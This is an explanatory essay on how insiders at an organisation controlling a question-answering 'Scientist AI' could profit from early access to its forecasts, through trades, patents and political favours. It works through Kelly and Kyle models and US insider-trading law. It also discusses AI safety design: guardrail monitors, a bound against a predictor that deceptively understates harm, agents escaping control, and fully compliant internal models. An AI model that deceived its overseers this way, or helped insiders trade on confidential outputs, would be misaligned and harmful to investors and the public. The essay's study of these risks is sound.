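# Self-dealing by those who control a powerful scientific AI: how early access to its predictions can be turned into private gain, and what prevents it

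## What the custodian of a scientific predictor knows before others

A scientific predictor is an AI system that answers questions about the world with probabilities and explanations, but has no goals and takes no actions of its own. Nobody has built a powerful one yet. If somebody does, the organisation that decides who may question it will be its custodian, whether that is a company, a nonprofit, a government body or a consortium. The custodian will learn some things before anyone else, and its lead time is the period between when it learns something and when the public does.

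The custodian's own people could use a prediction for their own benefit before others know it. Self-dealing means using a position of trust to benefit oneself at the expense of those the position exists to serve. Company directors, trustees and public officials have long been subject to rules against it. A predictor would extend the problem to a new group and give them advance knowledge on far more subjects than any one director or official has.

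### A machine that only answers questions

The closest design is the "Scientist AI", which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, was worried that AI agents, systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals, might one day escape human control. He wanted a machine that would study without acting, and in *Introducing LawZero* he compared it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

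The design has two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories that could explain them, each with a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. It does not pick the best theory and reason from that. It averages over all of them, giving each the weight that the data support. In its simplest form, with D for the data and T for a theory:

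$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose a publicly traded drug company is running a late-stage trial, the last large test before it asks regulators for approval. Someone at the custodian asks the predictor whether the trial will succeed. Two theories fit the data. Under the first, which has a weight of 0.8, the disease has a second biochemical route that the drug leaves open, and the trial has a 5% chance of success. Under the second, which has a weight of 0.2, there is no such route and the chance is 60%. The predictor therefore puts the overall chance of success at 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16. The trial will probably fail, and the predictor's explanation includes the second route.

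The obvious next question is which molecule would close both routes. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, currently describes it in *Research* as a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that scores them. In chemistry, it would produce a list of candidate molecules with a probability for each. If one scored far above the company's drug, the custodian would know both that the drug is about to fail and which molecule is better, and nobody outside would know either.

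The custodian can have this advantage even if the predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness. They keep the intelligence, limit the affordances to outputting probabilities, and try to remove the goals. The training data are fixed, and later events in the world do not feed back as rewards. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the same question gets the same answer. A hidden agenda also makes a theory longer to describe, which lowers its starting probability by a factor of 1,024 for every ten extra bits.

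In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which gives a formal bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, and the factor by which training might accidentally increase that share. They argue that both are small, because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so. The proof rests on assumptions that nobody has yet tested on a full system. Even if they all hold, the bound offers no protection against self-dealing, because a self-dealer profits from seeing honest predictions early, and the better the design works, the more that early access is worth.

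### The owners still have goals

Bengio and colleagues point out that an oracle's answers affect the world because people use them to make decisions. The misuses they list include bioweapons, tailored propaganda and plans for suppressing political opposition. They also describe how a user could turn the predictor into an agent, perhaps for military or economic ends, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers. To guard against these risks, they call for technical guardrails, security around the system's use, and law and regulation, and they say that technical solutions alone will not be enough.

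The guardrail is a second copy of the predictor, which estimates the chance that releasing an answer will cause harm and blocks the answer if the chance is too high. That makes sense for a request to design a nerve agent, but it helps much less with the drug trial. A forecast that a trial will fail is not dangerous in itself, and if everybody got it at once it might spare patients a useless treatment. The harm depends on who reads it first and what that person does next. A guardrail could in principle take that into account, but the custodian would have to give it the identity of the person asking and count a crooked trade among the harms.

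The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues excludes deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, which is a reasonable limit for a theorem. LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats the exclusion. Bengio told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that even if the technical problem is solved, people may still turn powerful AI on one another in the search for wealth and power. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he accepts that a safe method could do damage in the wrong hands, so LawZero has recruited people with experience in human rights and democratic values to guide its decisions. For now, the safeguard is their judgement. LawZero's board and advisory council include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino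 Cuéllar.

LawZero has little to guard yet. It launched on June 3, 2025, as TIME reported in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, with about 30 million US dollars and a little over a dozen researchers, by the count in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, a Berlin office, and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the split as 150 million Canadian dollars and 100 million euros. The design remains incomplete. For example, the July paper lists requirements for the step that sorts raw text into facts and mere claims, but gives no algorithm for it. Bengio also told CBS News that LawZero has moved towards shorter-term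 research goals.

LawZero may also not end up as the custodian. TRT World reported that, at the launch, Bengio described the aim as proving the method and then persuading donors, governments or AI labs to pay for training at the largest scale. A commercial lab that agreed would get the design without the oversight of LawZero's nonprofit board.

### When an answer turns into gain

Most of a predictor's output would be useless to a self-dealer, who can profit from a prediction only if it is accurate, exclusive, early and usable.

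Accuracy here means calibration. If a well-calibrated predictor gives each of a hundred trials an 84% chance of failure, about 84 will fail. A person can easily lose money by acting on one such forecast, but will probably not lose overall by acting on thirty at good prices. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to give the best estimate from the available data, and they accept that this estimate can be wrong where the data are thin. If the decisive results are on the drug company's own servers, the predictor cannot use them.

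The custodian also needs exclusive foresight, meaning accurate knowledge of a future event or an undiscovered fact that only its own side holds. If most investors already expect the trial to fail, the share price has fallen and the forecast is worth very little. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which criticizes the proposal, gives a reason to doubt that the custodian would have such foresight. It argues that a system barred from exploring the world will always trail the labs whose systems can explore, because observation alone often cannot separate cause from correlation. If so, somebody else would have the foresight. The proposal partly answers this objection by having the predictor pick the experiments that would be most informative. Humans run them, and the results go into the data for the next round. It is unclear whether that loop is fast enough to keep a lead.

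How early the custodian needs a forecast depends on its use. A trader needs it only shortly before the trial reports, whereas somebody who wants to build a firm around the better molecule needs it years ahead. The forecast must also concern something the custodian can buy, claim or bargain with. A predictor that settled the age of a distant galaxy would bring its custodian little besides prestige. Some forecasts can become wrong when people act on them. An election prediction can shift the vote if it becomes public, a problem that Bengio and colleagues discuss at length. The drug forecast is less vulnerable to this, because changes in the share price don't affect how the drug works in a patient.

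The trial meets all four conditions, and it can pay in several ways:

- **A trade.** An insider borrows the company's shares and sells them, then buys them back cheaply after the trial fails.
- **A patent.** The custodian files a claim on the better molecule before any chemist elsewhere has thought of it.
- **A startup.** A director puts money into a new firm to develop the molecule, knowing that the drug it would compete with is about to drop out.
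- **A political favour.** The custodian's head privately warns a minister who is about to promise public money for the failing drug, and the minister remembers it when the custodian next needs a licence.

The trade and the favour depend only on the forecast that the trial will fail, and the favour does not require a market. The patent depends on the molecule and would be valuable even if the trial succeeded, while the startup uses both findings.

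### Who does the dealing

An insider is any leader, employee, contractor or board member of the custodian who can query the predictor or see its outputs. In the simplest kind of self-dealing, an employee secretly queries the predictor and trades on the results from a relative's account. The custodian is a victim in this case, so it has its own reasons to keep and read logs.

A leader who acts with internal approval is harder to deal with. Suppose the director who backs the startup tells the board, whose members like the director and may want shares themselves, and they agree. An audit would then find no secret to uncover, the people who should object would already have consented, and those who bear the loss would have had no vote.

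An institution can also act for its own gain, by patenting the molecule in its own name or trading with its own funds, without any individual profiting personally. Whether this counts as self-dealing depends on whom the institution is meant to serve. A company that makes money for its shareholders this way doesn't betray them, even if the drug company's investors object, but a nonprofit with a duty to the public might breach that duty by doing the same.

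It can be hard to say which public a custodian serves. LawZero became a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, and it describes AI as a global public good. The Canadian and German governments now fund it. In LawZero's announcement of the funding, Canada's AI minister speaks of systems that "protect our interests" and of building AI "on Canadian terms". If a Canadian agency asked to see a forecast before anyone else, LawZero would have to choose between serving the global public and serving Canada's interests.

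### The nearest present case

No such predictor exists, so the closest evidence comes from companies whose staff already use AI models that the public cannot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice internal deployment and reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An employee of Anthropic, a rival company, said that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic more recently disclosed that its staff had used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development, and estimated that a preview version gave them an average fourfold gain in productivity.

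Stix and colleagues expect the practice to grow, because a model that can do an AI researcher's job may make the company more money if used internally than if sold to competitors. In a footnote, they also mention the rogue employee who uses an unreleased system for private ends. Such an employee may face fewer refusals than a customer would, because companies keep research versions of their models that comply with every request, including those the public version refuses.

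Outsiders can see very little of this. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, but a summary of catastrophic risks is unlikely to reveal a share trade. The European Union's code of practice asks for a description of how a model is being used. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither the law nor the code specifies what developers should reveal about internal deployments. They would like companies to disclose roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are.

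Staff at AI companies today are only partly comparable to a predictor's insiders. They get early access to a better tool, which they still have to put to use, whereas the predictor's insiders would have finished answers. Rivals often have a model nearly as good, so the staff's access is less exclusive. Present models are also less reliable sources because, Bengio and colleagues argue, training on human text and human approval pulls them towards what people would say or would like to hear. But today's insiders have one advantage, which is that a current agent can carry out much of a scheme itself, while a person with a predictor would have to carry out every step after getting the answer.

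The custodian's lead over the public could also last longer than that of an AI company's staff. AI companies mostly sell access to their systems, and release removes much of the staff's advantage, although *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that some important systems may never be released. A predictor's custodian might have a legitimate reason never to release it, because a system that can find better drugs can probably also help someone make more dangerous poisons. Restricting access for that reason would extend the lead of the few people who still had it, possibly by years.

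## How much early knowledge is worth

The insider in the drug example knows that the trial will probably fail and that a better molecule exists. The trial's result will come out within months whether or not anybody predicted it, but the molecule might stay unknown for decades if no chemist happens to look for it. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) calls the first kind of knowledge foreknowledge, which means learning early what will become known anyway, such as next year's weather, and the second kind discovery, which means learning what would otherwise stay hidden, such as whether a certain alloy is possible.

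### Gains at other people's expense

To compare what foreknowledge is worth to the person who has it with what it is worth to society as a whole, the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an economy whose only good is corn. Each person has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. Everyone puts the chance of a good harvest at 60%. People can trade claims that pay one unit of next year's corn either only if the harvest is good or only if it is bad. In his example, a good-year claim trades for 0.3 units of today's corn and a bad-year claim for 0.5.

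Now suppose one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. Her 80 bad-year claims are worthless, but nobody else knows that, so she sells them for 40 units of corn and buys 133 more good-year claims. She can do better by speculating. She converts everything she owns, worth 200 units, into good-year claims at the old price, and then tells everybody the news. The price of a good-year claim rises to 0.5 and her wealth rises to 333 units.

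If everybody had learned the news at once, the price would have risen just as far, but nobody would have been richer because there would have been no more corn than before. The secret forecaster's gain comes entirely from the people who traded with her. Hirshleifer concluded that this community should pay nothing for the forecast, although each member would pay a good deal to be the only one who had it.

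In a real economy people can act on a forecast, which gives it some public value. Hirshleifer therefore added an investment to the model. Each person can give up one unit of corn today for 2.5 extra units next year, but has to choose in advance whether to receive them only if the year is good or only if it is bad. If there is a public forecast of a good harvest, everybody chooses the good year. Someone with a secret forecast still chooses the bad year, because claims to bad-year corn sell for more, and sells the claims to the 2.5 units before others find out that they are worthless.

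Similarly, an early public forecast of the drug trial's failure would let the company stop the trial and spend the money on something else. An insider who bets against the shares gains nothing from that, and needs other investors to keep believing in the drug until the bet is in place. After that, the insider wants the news to come out quickly, as Hirshleifer's speculator does.

Discovery usually has more public value, because without it nobody would have the molecule. Economists usually worried that inventors earn too little because other people copy them. Eli Whitney, for example, patented his cotton gin in 1794 and spent years suing people who copied it, mostly without success. But Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney had overlooked another way to profit. The gin was bound to affect the prices of cotton, of land that could grow it and of enslaved people, as well as the prospects of warehouses,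 shippers and the competing wool trade. Whitney knew about the gin before anybody else and could have bet on all of these.

Hirshleifer called the improvement itself the technological effect of an invention, and the shifts of wealth that follow from price changes its pecuniary effect. The two can differ greatly in size. For example, a small change in locomotive design might lead planners to send a railway through a different valley, which would greatly change land prices in both valleys. He thought this weakened the case for patents, though he could not show that inventors would invent enough without them. A custodian can also profit from a discovery even if nobody patents it or makes anything from it. An insider who knows about the better molecule could bet against the company with the failing drug and buy shares in whichever firm supplies the new molecule's main ingredient.

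Hirshleifer listed several limits to this. An inventor may have little money to bet with. Selling the information is difficult, because anyone can claim to have a valuable forecast and a buyer cannot check it without hearing it. Other events can also spoil the bet. Whitney could not be sure that cotton would get cheaper, because many other things affect its price. A predictor with a public record of accurate forecasts would make the information much easier to sell, which matters to a custodian choosing between trading and selling access. Its forecasts would also account for many of those other events. A custodian with little money would still be limited in how much it could bet.

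### Betting again and again

A person with early knowledge but little money can make a lot by reinvesting, and *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) works out how fast. It imagines a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before anyone else hears them. If the wire is always right, he can stake everything and double his money with each game. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything each time will eventually leave him with nothing, so he has to decide what share of his money to risk.

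The modern counterpart of his bet is an event contract, which pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket sell them. Take a contract that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if a drug trial fails, and let *p* be the true probability of failure. An insider who starts with capital *V*₀ spends a fraction *f* of it on such contracts each time. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so after *W* wins and *L* losses the insider has

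$$V = (1+f)^W (1-f)^L \, V_0$$

Over many bets, the share of wins approaches *p*. Taking logarithms to base 2 and dividing by the number of bets gives the average growth per bet, in doublings:

$$G(f) = p \log_2(1+f) + (1-p)\log_2(1-f)$$

Growth is fastest where the derivative is zero, which means p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and so f = 2p − 1. The insider should therefore stake 80% of the capital when *p* is 0.9 and nothing when it is 0.5. Putting this value of *f* back into the formula gives

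$$G = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) = 1 - H(p)$$

Here *H*(*p*) is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the outcome, measured in bits. A growth rate of one bit means the money doubles with every bet.

| True probability | Share of capital to stake | Growth per bet | Multiple after ten typical bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.03 bits | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0.12 bits | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.28 bits | 6.9 |
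| 0.9 | 80% | 0.53 bits | 40 |

With a 0.9 probability of winning each bet, nine wins and one loss turn $10,000 into about $397,000, while at 0.6, six wins and four losses turn it into about $12,200. For small advantages, the growth rate rises with the square of the probability's distance from 50%, so a forecaster who improves from 0.6 to 0.7 makes their money grow roughly four times as fast.

The multiples in the table assume typical luck. If each bet has a true probability of 0.9 of winning, an insider will win eight or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time, and eight wins give only a 4.4-fold gain.

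The other assumptions are harder to meet. The most dangerous is that the insider knows *p*, which makes the predictor's calibration very important to a self-dealer. If the predictor is overconfident and gives 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6, the insider stakes 80% of their money on each bet. After ten bets, six of them won, the insider has lost about 95% of the money.

The contract also has to be mispriced. In the drug example, the trial has an 84% chance of failing. If the contract already costs 80 cents, Kelly's general formula gives a growth rate of less than 0.01 bits per bet, though the forecast is just as accurate.

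The bets must be independent as well. Ten trials of drugs for the same disease may all depend on one theory of how the disease works, and if the predictor is wrong about that theory, all ten bets can lose together. Each bet must also pay out before the next one begins, so ten contracts that each take three months to settle take two and a half years. Fees slow the growth further, and Kelly showed that they make some bets not worth placing.

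Finally, somebody must be willing to sell contracts at 50 cents no matter how many the insider wants. Kelly saw that this was unlikely, because when odds are too generous, people bet more and the odds get worse. He expected the same to happen in the stock market.

### How much a market can absorb

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, built a model of this effect that economists still use. It has three kinds of traders. One insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash for a house. Market makers take the other side of everyone's orders but see only the total. They can't tell whether a large sale comes from the insider or from noise traders, so they set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that total.

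In the one-period version, everybody trades once. Suppose market makers move the price by *λ* dollars for every share in the total order. An insider who expects the share to be worth *d* dollars more than its current price, and buys *x* shares, expects to push the price up by *λx* and to make a profit of

$$(d - \lambda x)\,x$$

This is largest when x = d/2λ, which means that the insider buys until the price has moved halfway to the true value. Market makers know that an insider would do this and choose *λ* so that they break even on average. If the share's value has a standard deviation of *σ*ᵥ around its current price, and uninformed trading has a standard deviation of *σ*ᵤ shares, *λ* comes out as *σ*ᵥ/2*σ*ᵤ and the insider's expected profit is

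$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_u$$

Kyle's insider knows the value exactly, whereas a predictor gives only an estimate. If its signal has a correlation of *ρ* with the true value, the best estimates vary less than the values themselves do, with a standard deviation of *ρσ*ᵥ. The insider in the model cares only about average profit and so trades on the estimate as if it were the value. The expected profit becomes

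$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_u$$

If a share's value has a standard deviation of $10, uninformed trading amounts to 100,000 shares and the correlation is 0.8, the insider can expect to make ½ × 0.8 × $10 × 100,000 = $400,000.

Market depth is the number of shares it takes to move the price by a dollar, and here it is 25,000. If the predictor's estimate is $8 below the current price, the insider sells 100,000 shares. The sale lowers the price by $4 on average, and the insider earns the remaining $4 on each share. Selling 200,000 shares would lower the price by $8 and leave no profit.

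The formula does not include the insider's wealth, so a billionaire with the same forecast would also make $400,000. Kelly's exponential growth therefore stops once the stakes are large compared with the depth of the market. Ten typical bets at 90% turn $10,000 into about $400,000, but the next ten would require stakes of hundreds of thousands of dollars and soon millions, and very few event contracts could absorb such sums without the price moving.

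To earn more than this, an insider needs deeper markets or more of them. Doubling the amount of uninformed trading doubles the profit, so a forecast about a large drug company or the price of oil is worth far more than an equally good one about a tiny biotech firm. A scientific AI would also make predictions about many subjects, and a thousand trades a year like the one above would bring in $400 million. The number of markets therefore matters when judging whether trading profits could be turned into political power.

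Trading also reveals the insider's information. In the one-period model, the price reflects half of that information after the trade. Uncertainty about the share's value, measured as a variance, falls half as much as it would if the insider revealed everything. With many rounds of trading, the insider splits the sale into small orders that are hard to tell from noise. The price then absorbs the information gradually and reflects all of it by the end of trading. An outsider who watches the share fall can learn something about the trial without seeing the predictor's answer. If a second insider has the same forecast and the two do not coordinate, each has a reason to trade before the other, and the price adjusts much faster.

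Kyle assumes that market makers know how good an insider's information might be, but they would not know this about a secret predictor. As long as they underestimated the predictor, they would adjust the price too little, and the insiders using it would make more than the formula gives. Market makers would eventually become more careful after repeated losses, but the insiders might already have made a great deal of money by then. Whether the insiders could keep the profits would depend on insider-trading law.

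### Predicting drug trials

A case much like the drug example occurred in September 2026, when Novartis, a Swiss drug company, reported that del-desiran, its treatment for a rare form of muscular dystrophy, had missed its goal in a late-stage trial. Novartis's chief executive had predicted that the drug's sales would peak at $5 billion a year. The company's shares fell by 11%, a loss of $30 billion in market value. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Copenhagen startup called BioinvestGPT had simulated the trial in July and predicted that the benefit would be insignificant.

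Someone who had borrowed and sold $1 million of Novartis shares just before the announcement would have made about $110,000 before costs. Nobody could have made anything close to the $30 billion, because selling on that scale would have pushed the price down long before the result came out.

BioinvestGPT had shared forecasts of several prominent trials with Reuters before the results were known, and five of the first six were right. That is a good record, but six trials are very few, and somebody tossing a coin would do at least as well about 11% of the time. The one wrong forecast was also an expensive mistake. The startup predicted success for pelacarsen, another Novartis drug, which then failed to reduce the risk of major heart attacks and strokes.

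Larger tests give less impressive results. For *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) assembled 857 questions about 240 trials whose results were not public before the end of August 2025. They checked this by having AI models search the web, medical databases and press releases for earlier mentions of the results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 58% on whether a trial would reach its endpoint, the outcome that researchers choose in advance to judge a drug. They scored about 74% on whether the drug would do significantly better than the comparison treatment. Guessing would score 50% on either question.

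Much simpler methods did about as well. A small neural network trained on basic facts about past trials, such as their phase and number of patients, scored 68% on both kinds of question. The language models did better in some cases when given the results of similar completed trials, but they often missed a small difference in design that changed the outcome.

The scores also varied a lot between sets of trials. On an earlier set, Opus 4.5 had scored 80% on the endpoint questions, but Wang and colleagues suspected that some of the trial results were in its training data. They did not suspect this of GPT-5, yet its score also fell, from 78% to 58%, so the later trials may have been harder to predict. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A score against guesswork is also a poor measure of profit, because investors have usually worked out the easy cases and the share price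 already reflects them.

Private training may make a model's predictions more accurate. OpenAI and the startup Babylon Biosciences trained o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, on scientific literature and the findings of 430 trials. Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes* reports that the training raised the model's chance of ranking a successful trial above a failed one from 65% to 84%. These are the companies' own figures, but if they hold up, an organisation with good data and a specially trained model could know considerably more than somebody using the public version.

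Bristol Myers Squibb is using Anthropic's Claude to assess an early-stage drug's chances in trials, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development*, and the two companies plan to evaluate in 2027 whether this improves decisions.

### Forecasting for points and for money

AI has improved faster at forecasting ordinary news events. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said its professional forecasters were still better than AI and projected that they would stay ahead until about mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence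 now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

"Level" here means that the Institute found no statistically significant difference. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, makes this point and adds that the tournament results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. The cup's entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and its questions cover only about four months.

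AI is also weaker at conditional forecasts, which an insider would want to use. These estimate what will happen if something else happens first, such as how a rival's share price would move if a trial failed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the piece thought the systems had improved since but were still behind the best humans.

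Some forecasters have used AI to bet real money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. That is almost sixteen doublings, which is the typical result of about thirty bets at 50 cents, sized by Kelly's formula, when the true probability is 0.9. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what most people with a similar system would earn. Starting with $35 made it easier, because for a long time the bets were too small to affect prices.

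FutureSearch, another forecasting company, started with $100,000 on Kalshi in June and was up 6% in September. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the company also claims to have beaten the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by general rises and falls, and to have beaten prediction markets by similar margins. The stock-market figure rests only on the company's word, and a 25% lead over one period could be luck. The Kalshi gain is smaller and closer to what a skilled investor might expect.

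Everyone in these examples worked largely from information that others could also buy or look up. A custodian's insiders would have the results of experiments that nobody else had seen. Their advantage could be larger than FutureSearch's 6%, but these examples cannot show by how much.

### How long the lead lasts

An insider's advantage shrinks as other people get similar tools. A Preseen founder says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are currently the quickest buyers of AI forecasts. Customers of the British startup Mantic already use its forecasts when they trade.

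Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, simulated markets in which neural networks learned from past prices and other public data and then traded with one another. As more traders adopted a stronger model, the benefit of having it fell by 44%. This happened because traders who already had the model moved the price when they traded on their analysis, and everyone else could then learn part of that analysis from the price.

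Prices conveyed less private information, however, because a trader with a good forecast from public data has less reason to respond to a private clue. In one of Shimao's calculated markets, the precision with which prices conveyed private information fell by about 16% after traders adopted advanced AI and retrained it. If real markets behave like this, a predictor that only analyses public data will lose much of its trading value as rivals catch up. A fact from the custodian's own laboratory would keep its value better, because the price would be less likely to reflect it already.

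Evidence for this outside simulations is limited. Shimao gave two language models the same financial information about companies, along with a made-up private estimate of each company's next earnings. The newer model responded about 6% less to the estimate than the older one. This supports the idea that private information matters less to a trader who can analyze public data better, but it does not show that anyone's profits fell. The 44% figure is also an average of only three training runs.

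Publicly available models put a limit on the custodian's lead time even if nobody trades. The lead on a given forecast ends when the event becomes public, or earlier if outsiders have a model that can make the same forecast and think to ask for it. With *T* for the time until the event and *ℓ* for the number of months by which available models trail the predictor,

$$\text{lead time} \le \min(T, \ell)$$

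Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If a scientific predictor had the same lead, an insider who learned in July that a trial would fail in September could trade on that knowledge for the full two months, because outsiders would not catch up until after the failure. An insider who used the predictor to find a better molecule would need years to develop it, and after about six months a chemist elsewhere could find the same molecule with a publicly available model. A short lag therefore does little to prevent trades, but it can greatly reduce the value of a discovery that the custodian has not yet patented.

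Six months is one writer's estimate for forecasting in general, and it applies to products that their owners can withdraw or restrict. Models that anyone can download would be a firmer limit, since nobody can take them back, but they may be further behind. In some areas the gap may be very small. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

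The lag also applies to each question separately, so a custodian that stays six months ahead gains a new lead with every new forecast, even as its old leads expire. Its insiders can keep profiting for as long as the gap remains. Outsiders with an equally good model may still not catch up if the forecasts depend on data from experiments that only the custodian has run.

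## Staff who trade on the outputs

Suppose an employee of the custodian looks up the drug trial, sees an 84% chance of failure and sells borrowed shares in the drug company a month before the result comes out. In the United States, whether this is insider trading depends on whom she deceived, while in the European Union it depends mainly on what kind of information she had.

No US statute defines insider trading. Prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, usually rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbid deception in connection with buying or selling securities. From these general bans on fraud, judges have developed a test with four parts:

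1. The trader had material nonpublic information, meaning information that is not yet public and that a reasonable investor would consider important.
2. The trader owed somebody a duty of trust and confidence.
3. The trader breached that duty by secretly using the information.
4. The trader bought or sold a security.

Her broker's records would prove the trade, and the forecast is probably material. Say the shares cost $50 and would rise to $70 if the trial succeeded or fall to $30 if it failed. At that price, investors are treating the two results as equally likely. With the predictor's probabilities, a share is worth 0.16 × $70 + 0.84 × $30 = $36.40, which is 27% less. The forecast doesn't have to be certain to be material, because US courts weigh how likely an event is and how much it would matter to the company. A defence lawyer might do better to argue that no reasonable investor would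 rely on an untested predictor, though that argument would weaken with each forecast that came true.

### Whom the employee deceived

Duty and breach are harder to prove. Vincent Chiarella worked in the composing room of Pandick Press, a New York financial printer, where he handled announcements of five corporate takeover bids in 1975 and 1976. The documents used false company names, but according to LexPlug's *Chiarella v. United States*, he deduced which companies the bidders wanted to buy. He bought shares in them before the bids became public, and a jury convicted him of securities fraud.

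In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Chiarella's conviction. It held that having material nonpublic information does not by itself oblige a trader to disclose it or forgo the trade. That duty comes from a relationship of trust between the two sides of the trade, and Chiarella was, in the Court's words, "a complete stranger who dealt with the sellers only through impersonal market transactions".

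Under the classical theory of insider trading, a company's directors and staff have a relationship of trust with its shareholders, and they take unfair advantage of those shareholders if they trade the company's shares on what they have learned at work. The theory would apply to a manager at the drug company who saw the trial data and sold shares. It would not apply to the custodian's employee if she traded the drug company's shares, because she has no such relationship with its shareholders, just as Chiarella had none with his sellers. It would apply to her if the custodian were a listed company and she bought its shares after the predictor found the better molecule but before the custodian announced it.

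Chiarella took his information from documents that the bidders had entrusted to his employer. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether he had wronged the bidders, because prosecutors had never put that argument to the jury.

The Supreme Court took up the question seventeen years later in the case of James O'Hagan, a partner at the law firm Dorsey & Whitney. According to LexPlug's *United States v. O'Hagan*, the British company Grand Metropolitan hired the firm in July 1988 to help with a possible bid for Pillsbury, an American food company. O'Hagan bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million when the bid became public. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he owed one to his firm and its client.

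Misappropriation means trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to the person or body it came from. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that this is fraud. A company has the exclusive right to use its confidential information, and the justices compared secretly using it for oneself to embezzlement. The trader deceives the source of the information by pretending to be loyal to it.

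Under this theory the custodian's employee has probably committed fraud. She learned the forecast through her job, the custodian expected her to keep it confidential, and she secretly used it for herself. Trading through a relative's account would not protect her. US law also punishes people who improperly pass on inside information for others to trade on.

Because the wrong lies in deceiving the source, a trader who tells the source about the planned trade beforehand does not violate section 10(b). Donna Nagy, in *Reframing the Misappropriation Theory of Insider Trading Liability*, argued soon after the decision that the Court had made the theory too narrow and that this would frustrate later prosecutions. For a predictor, the gap would matter most when the custodian approves the trade, because an ordinary employee who announced her plan would probably lose her access or her job.

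### Forecasts from public data

The employee might reply that she had no inside information, because the predictor used only medical journals, trial registries and other public sources. Analysts routinely trade on conclusions they draw from such sources. If an unconnected hedge fund built its own predictor and got the same 84%, it could sell the shares without breaking US law, because it would owe no duty to anybody.

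However, the employee did not do the analysis herself. The custodian paid for the predictor and kept the answer private. The justices in O'Hagan's case relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), which is probably the closest precedent. A reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* had told brokers what would appear in his upcoming columns about particular shares. The columns contained no inside information from the companies, but they moved prices because investors respected them. The Court unanimously upheld the reporter's convictions for mail and wire fraud, because the newspaper owned the contents of the columns until it published them. The justices split evenly on the securities-fraud charges.

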